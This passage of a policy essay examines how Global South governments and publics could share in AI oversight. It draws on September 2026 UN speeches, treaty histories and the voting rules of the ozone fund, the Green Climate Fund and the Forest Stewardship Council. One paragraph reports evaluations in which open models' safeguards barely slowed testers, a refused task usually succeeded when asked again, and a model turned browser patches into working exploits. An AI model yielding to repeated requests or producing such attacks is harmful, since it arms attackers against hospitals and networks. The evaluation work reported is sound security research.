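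A Buenos Aires resident would have had good reason to want CELS on an oversight body alongside the city or national government, or perhaps in place of both.

### Four governments at the UN

Governments can also be compared with their publics through their speeches at the UN in September 2026. Four large countries in the Global South each took a different position.

In a statement that Vice President Kashim Shettima read to the UN General Assembly, Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people. He also demanded at least two permanent seats for Africa on the Security Council. Nigeria's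 government thus wants more African power at the UN but did not ask the UN to restrain AI.

President Javier Milei of Argentina went further. He promised not to regulate AI in advance, to cut taxes for AI companies and to limit the liability of those that operate with AI agents. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) notes that Argentina was then debating a bill to allow non-human corporations. Milei was partly trying to attract investors, so the speech may not fully reflect what his government would accept in a negotiation. If Argentina does limit liability, some of the people harmed by those agents could be Uruguayans, who have no vote in Argentina or the United States.

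Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that during the same visit he called for greater inclusion of the Global South in AI governance. National control and international inclusion could conflict, because a strong international body with Indian members might set rules that India's own developers would have to follow.

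Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned the Security Council that a slowdown must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Dar argued that if a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else, a safety policy could exclude the others from the technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) shows that Dar also wanted guardrails and human control over how AI systems develop. He said that decisions about the risks could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals" and preferred UN forums open to every country. Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation.

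Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the Assembly that the Global South could not become a place for data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He pointed to the water, energy and land that data centres need.

A delegate who held one seat for the whole Global South would have to choose between Argentina's promise not to regulate in advance and Pakistan's request for guardrails. A shared seat would therefore be a poor substitute for separate ones, though better than none.

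Of the four governments, India's has the best evidence that it spoke for its people. 89% of Indians trusted their own country, which is at least consistent with Jaishankar's argument for national control. But six in ten or more also trusted the United States, so they don't seem to have seen national control as the only safe option.

Nigeria is harder to judge. Most Nigerians told Pew they trusted the EU and the United States to regulate AI, which suggests they don't see foreign regulators as a threat. The survey doesn't show how strict they want the rules to be. Among Claude users, those in sub-Saharan Africa were the least negative about AI, at 24%, which fits Tinubu's speech better. But Nigerians who use Claude may be among the "enterprising young people" he praises in it, and are unlikely to be typical of the country.

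Pew found that roughly a third or fewer of Argentines trusted the EU to regulate AI. Milei might welcome that figure, but people who distrust the EU can still want to sue a company whose AI agent empties their bank account. Pew didn't ask Argentines about liability, and it didn't survey Pakistan.

### Governments that silence their critics

Some governments would use power over an AI company against their own people. In June 2021 Nigeria suspended Twitter after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Nigeria lifted the suspension seven months later, after Twitter agreed to set up a legal entity and appoint a representative in the country. A West African regional court later held that the suspension had violated freedom of expression. The two powers Nigeria used, blocking a service and requiring a local representative, also look like promising ways to protect foreign publics.

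Pakistan blocked the same network, by then called X, for more than a year from February 2024. In January 2025 its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to spread false information likely to cause fear or disorder. Journalists protested that officials would use the law against them. The government may be sincere in requesting inclusive AI governance, but a Pakistani journalist could reasonably ask whether the government's critics would be included.

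How much this matters depends on which power a government gets. An official who may check whether a new model helps people make pathogens can do little with that power to hurt a newspaper, but one who can read users' conversations or make a developer block answers about corruption could do a great deal. Access to test results on cyberattacks falls in between, because a government could use a newly discovered weakness to break into its critics' phones. An international agreement could let governments see safety tests and incident reports while keeping users' data, political content and the most dangerous technical details out of their reach.

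American institutions arguably have no better claim to speak for Nigerians than Nigeria's own government does. Tinubu won the 2023 election with about 8.8 million votes, equal to roughly 4% of Nigeria's population. Donald Trump's 77 million votes in 2024 equaled less than 1% of the world's population, and being Nigerian gave no one the right to vote in that election. Nigerians can try to vote Tinubu out in early 2027, but they have no vote on who oversees developers in the United States. Even among Americans, only one in five told Anthropic they trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI.

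But the reply is a stronger argument against American claims to represent the world than for giving Nigeria's government control. A Nigerian journalist might prefer to have an unelected American group represent her on surveillance and her own government represent her on access to new models. If both held seats, neither could claim to speak for all Nigerians, and she could take a complaint to whichever was more likely to listen. Who represents her would matter least on engineered pandemics, which she and the officials who want to silence her have the same reason to prevent.

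## Whether wider inclusion slows or weakens oversight

Supporters of oversight by a few states expect delays whenever an oversight body adds members, because small groups agree more easily. For example, a Nigerian journalist and the officials who want to silence her may both want protection from an engineered pandemic, but a council that needed both of them to approve a safety order might issue it too late.

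Sumaya Nur Adan published a reply, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Adan grants that a small group can agree sooner, but argues that excluding most countries tends to backfire. AI capabilities spread, so rules written by a few countries will eventually need many others to follow them. Countries left out at the start will be harder to win over later, especially if the rules treat the spread of technology as a danger while they see it as development. In the meantime, they may join a rival grouping.

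### How far capabilities have spread

Adan's claim that capabilities spread is the easiest to check, because several organisations now measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's had grown from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

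Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, which the US government ordered Anthropic in June to withhold from foreigners. Within five months of Fable 5's launch, anyone abroad with enough chips could download and run a higher-scoring model.

An overall score is a poor guide to any particular danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures don't show the gap steadily closing, but a lasting gap of a few months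 is enough for Adan's argument, since a treaty usually takes years.

Attacks using open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model and $46 with GLM-5.2, the best-performing open model. The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, asking again was usually enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

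In late June, while the US government was still restricting Fable 5, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as an admission that nobody can limit these abilities to trusted users any longer.

How much this supports Adan's argument depends on what the rules are meant to do. Running a downloaded model is much easier than training one, and the companies that train the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. The United States and China could still do most of what is needed to stop a dangerous frontier model before its release, but every country with a police force and a hospital network matters if the aim is to stop criminals from using a model that has already been released. Adan's example is software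 for designing biological molecules, which takes far less computing power than a frontier model. A university almost anywhere could build and publish such a tool, and one careless government would be enough to put everyone at risk.

Chesterman also thinks the strongest argument for inclusion may be that a regime has to be global to work, since bad actors can move to countries outside it. He notes that human rights law grew as many states accepted weak commitments first and were asked for strong ones later. That process is too slow to help much with a model due for release next month, but it suits rules on misuse, which countries will need for decades.

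Evidence on rival groupings is weaker. China's new AI cooperation organisation, which no Western country has joined, looks like what Adan predicted. But Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, and China would probably have wanted its own organisation anyway. Joining also hasn't stopped Pakistan, a founding member, from taking part in the UN's discussions.

### Two treaties that rich countries abandoned

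Adan cites two treaties as evidence that later consent is hard to win, saying they "seemingly faltered" because their drafters excluded so many countries. The history of both treaties suggests a different reason.

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have let foreign investors sue governments that treated them unfairly. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating it in 1995 and expected poorer countries to sign later. A few of those, including Brazil and Argentina, attended as observers. In 1997 campaigners, including Public Citizen, the American group now suing OpenAI, published a leaked draft online. Unions, environmentalists and film-makers in the rich countries objected. The negotiating governments already disagreed about protection for French and Canadian culture and American sanctions on companies that traded with Cuba. France pulled out in October 1998,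 and the talks ended that December.

The agreement failed before anyone asked poorer countries to sign it, so they never had the chance to refuse. At the World Trade Organization, where they did have a say on investment rules, their participation made agreement less likely. The European Union and Japan wanted the organisation to negotiate such rules, but many developing countries objected, and it dropped the subject from its trade round in 2004. An advocate of small groups could cite this as proof that inclusion blocks agreement. A developing country could answer that the agreement it blocked was a bad one, and that countries need a seat so they can block bad agreements.

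The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement came closer to taking effect. The United States, Japan, the European Union and several others, including Mexico and Morocco, negotiated it largely in secret between 2008 and 2010. India and China criticised it at the World Trade Organization. India feared that customs officers would seize its generic medicines on their way to other poor countries, as Dutch officers had already done under EU rules. But Europeans worried about internet freedom stopped the treaty. They marched in Poland and then across the continent in early 2012, and that July the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The treaty needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

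Both failures are better evidence that secrecy angers a government's own public than that excluded countries retaliate. Indian objections may have given European campaigners some of their arguments, but India had no vote in the European Parliament.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that succeeded, supports Adan better. Rich countries did much of the early work on this 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. They used few of these chemicals then, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be buying refrigerators, and cheap refrigerators used them. Without those two countries the treaty would eventually have failed. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the other parties had agreed to pay for the switch to safer chemicals through a fund that poorer countries would help to run. So the early parties could persuade the latecomers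 to join, but the latecomers could set conditions.

### The ozone fund's double majority

That fund, the Multilateral Fund, has a 14-member executive committee. Seven members come from developing countries and seven from the rest, and each group picks its own. Under UNEP's *Annex X*, the committee's terms of reference, members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group.

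If all 14 members vote on closing a factory programme, the proposal needs ten votes for a two-thirds majority, including at least four of the seven donors and four of the seven recipients. Seven donors and three recipients could not pass it, but six donors and four recipients could. Any four members of one group, or any five members overall, can therefore block a proposal, but no country can do so alone. UNEP's *Executive Committee* says the rule is meant to keep either group from dominating the fund. The members it lists include Cuba, India, Lesotho, the United States and Japan.

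In practice the committee has worked by consensus, and the voting rule has mattered mainly because it gives each side a reason to compromise. The committee meets two or three times a year and approves larger projects, including any above $500,000 in one category defined by its rules. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls, and Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and an example of swift action. The voting rule doesn't fully explain this success, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Still, giving poorer countries half the votes didn't prevent the protocol from succeeding.

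### How the Green Climate Fund got rid of the single veto

The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has 24 board members, half from developed countries and half from developing ones. Until 2019 the board could act only by consensus, so any member could block a project. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that Britain refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay in 2017, and that the United States blocked a Chinese project in 2018, even though it had gone back on a promise to give the fund another $2 billion. Down To Earth reported that members spent a July 2018 meeting arguing over procedure and never discussed proposals worth nearly $1 billion.

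Rich and developing countries both had reason to fear a vote. Bose (2019), in *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*, recalls that in 2014 the rich countries wanted votes in proportion to their contributions, which the others rejected. By 2019 donors would give new money only if the board adopted some kind of voting rule. Eight members negotiated until three in the morning and agreed on one. Bose writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but some of those countries' board members told him they were comfortable with the result.

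Under the new rule, once members have exhausted all efforts at consensus, a proposal passes if four-fifths of those voting support it, unless four or more rich countries, or four or more poor ones, vote against it. With all 24 members voting, a proposal needs 20 votes, so it can pass if two rich and two poor countries vote against it, but not if all four opponents are rich or all four are poor.

The board soon used the rule, approving $100 million in November 2019 for a green investment fund in the Chinese province of Shandong. The vote was 19 to 2, with one abstention, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions*. This was apparently the project the United States had blocked the year before. The 19 votes were 90% of those cast, and two objectors were too few to block the approval.

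Before the rule passed, Liberia's Jeremiah Sokan raised the least developed countries' complaint that, with one seat on the board, they would need three allies to block a decision that hurt them. Liberia is on the same side of the board as China and Saudi Arabia, so giving that side half the votes doesn't give Liberia much influence.

Members can also argue over whether it is time to vote. *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* (Bose, 2021) describes a 2021 meeting where the co-chairs ruled that members should keep discussing a disputed policy on measuring results. Rich countries wanted to end the discussion and objected. The board then voted 12 to 8 for the ruling, with four abstentions, but this was only 60% of the votes cast, and confirming the ruling required four-fifths. One co-chair concluded that the board was divided and asked a small group to keep working on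 the policy, which it settled by the last day. Even so, the board approved $501 million for four projects at that meeting.

The fund's inclusiveness may not explain why it was slow. By 2019 it had paid out 10% of the money it had approved in its first four years, compared with 17% for the Climate Investment Funds, 26% for the Global Environment Facility and 42% for the Adaptation Fund, according to Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute. Thwaites partly blamed the organisations that carry out the projects. The World Bank, for example, took three and a half years to sign its project agreements after the fund accredited it. The Adaptation Fund, the fastest of the four, gives developing countries about two-thirds of its board seats, though its small projects are easier to pay for quickly.

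Approvals later sped up. The board had committed about $5.2 billion by July 2019, and in 2025 the Green Climate Fund announced a portfolio of $18 billion, including a record $1.2 billion approved at a single meeting. President Trump had cancelled $4 billion in American pledges earlier that year. The fund had also grown and gained experience, so the voting rule isn't the only possible reason. But each side held 12 board seats both before and after the rule changed, which suggests that a single member's power to veto had been a bigger obstacle than the number of countries represented.

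### Weighted votes at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, splits its votes equally among environmental, social and economic chambers, according to its *Global Governance & Staff*. Northern and southern members have equal votes within each chamber.

Suppose there are 300 votes, with 100 for each chamber, split equally between its northern and southern members. If the environmental chamber had 160 northern members and 40 southern ones, each northern member would have about 0.31 of a vote and each southern member 1.25. Under FSC's published conditions, a motion needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in every chamber. A motion with 90 votes from the environmental chamber, 80 from the social and 45 from the economic would have 215 votes, or 72% of the total, but would fail because it lacked a majority in the economic chamber.

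Unlike the two funds, the council doesn't count the South's votes separately when deciding whether a motion has passed. The table shows the effect if everyone votes and the richer side is as united as the rule requires.

| Body | Votes on each side | Fewest votes from the poorer side that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 | 9 (75%) |
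| Forest Stewardship Council | 150 (in the example) | 50 (33%) |

All three bodies formally give poorer countries equal weight, but the Forest Stewardship Council could pass a motion with two-thirds of its southern votes against it.

FSC is also slow. Its general assembly normally meets every three years, and according to FSC's record of one assembly, any motion members hadn't voted on by the close was lost. Separate chambers also don't guarantee strict rules. At the 2022 assembly in Bali, members voted to allow certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, an account by the campaign group Earthsight, reports that large majorities in all three chambers supported this, and that many environmental groups were keener than the companies. Earthsight also accuses industry of blocking other reforms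 there.

Research on whether the label protects forests is mixed. In 2018, Allen Blackman and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on deforestation in Mexico. In 2024, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues found more large mammals in certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo than in uncertified ones. We can't tell from either study whether a council run by northern companies alone would have done better or worse.

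### When a deadlock leaves the model running

The climate and ozone funds show that a body with equal votes can make decisions. They don't show that it could stop a dangerous AI model, where a deadlock could do much more harm. When the Green Climate Fund's board can't agree on a solar project, the money goes unspent and the board can try again in a few months, whereas criminals using a model to attack hospitals would continue their attacks while a council failed to agree on withdrawing it.

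A rule that requires broad agreement protects the public when the council votes before a model's release, but protects the developer when the vote comes afterwards. Under the climate fund's rule, if twenty members voted for that withdrawal and four developing countries whose companies depend on the model voted against it, the model would stay online. If the council had instead voted before the release, with twenty members in favour and the same four countries against, the model would have stayed off the market.

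A council could make caution the default in both cases, but four rich countries could then keep a model from a clinic in Bangladesh that needs it. Pakistan fears this kind of gatekeeping, and it could happen even in an inclusive body.

Overseeing AI developers differs from running a climate fund or certifying timber in other ways too. Both donors and recipients want a climate fund to spend its money, and a timber company applies for certification because it hopes to sell more wood. But a developer ordered to withdraw its best model loses revenue, and its home government may take its side. A fund can correct its mistakes by cutting off later payments, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that a developer has published. A committee that meets three times a year would also have missed the entire 18-day suspension in June.

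### Acting first and answering afterwards

A small body could act at once in an emergency and answer to a wider one later. Trade law already works this way. A country that changes its technical rules for products normally has to tell other members of the World Trade Organization in advance. If it faces an urgent safety problem, it may act first, but it must then notify the other members immediately, explain the problem, and accept and consider their written comments.

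The same approach can deal with secrets. An independent Ombudsperson hears requests from people who want to come off the Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and some governments trust that official with confidential evidence. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Council. A deadlock in the committee therefore favours the person on the list.

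Suppose the US government orders a developer to withdraw a closed model everywhere because officials have found a way to make it design a pathogen. The order could take effect within the hour, without anyone else's approval. Within 24 hours, officials would notify a contact in every government, giving the model's name, the general kind of danger and how long they expect the order to last. The developer would tell its customers the same. Officials would keep the method secret. Attackers would learn little from the notice, since they would already have noticed that the model was gone.

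During the next week, officials would have to read written evidence from anyone affected, in any country. A power company in Warsaw might show that it needed the model to keep its network running, or a laboratory in Pretoria might report seeing the same flaw in a second model. If officials restored access early for some American hospitals, foreign hospitals could apply on the same terms.

The developer, any government, or perhaps ten affected organisations from at least three countries could then ask for a review. A wider body of states would already have chosen three reviewers, at most one of them from the United States, under the ozone fund's double majority. The reviewers would have clearance to read the evidence and two weeks to decide whether the danger was real and whether the order was broader than necessary. If they found the order unjustified, it would lapse after a week unless the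 government publicly explained why it was keeping it.

That leaves the final decision to Washington, and an American government probably wouldn't accept less control. It might well refuse to show the evidence to two foreigners, although British officials already test American models before release. An order as short as June's would expire before the reviewers reported, but their finding could still influence the next order. The wider body would meet later to examine the published findings and revise the procedure. It would not see the secret evidence, so it would rely on the three reviewers to assess that evidence on its behalf, though it could replace them.

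The procedure would be less useful for an open-weight model. The most valuable part would then be the notice to other governments, because it would give their hospitals and power companies time to prepare.

It would also need to cover the opposite mistake, when the US government leaves a harmful model online. If officials in Lagos had evidence that a model was helping attackers, they should be able to ask the same reviewers why it had not been taken down.
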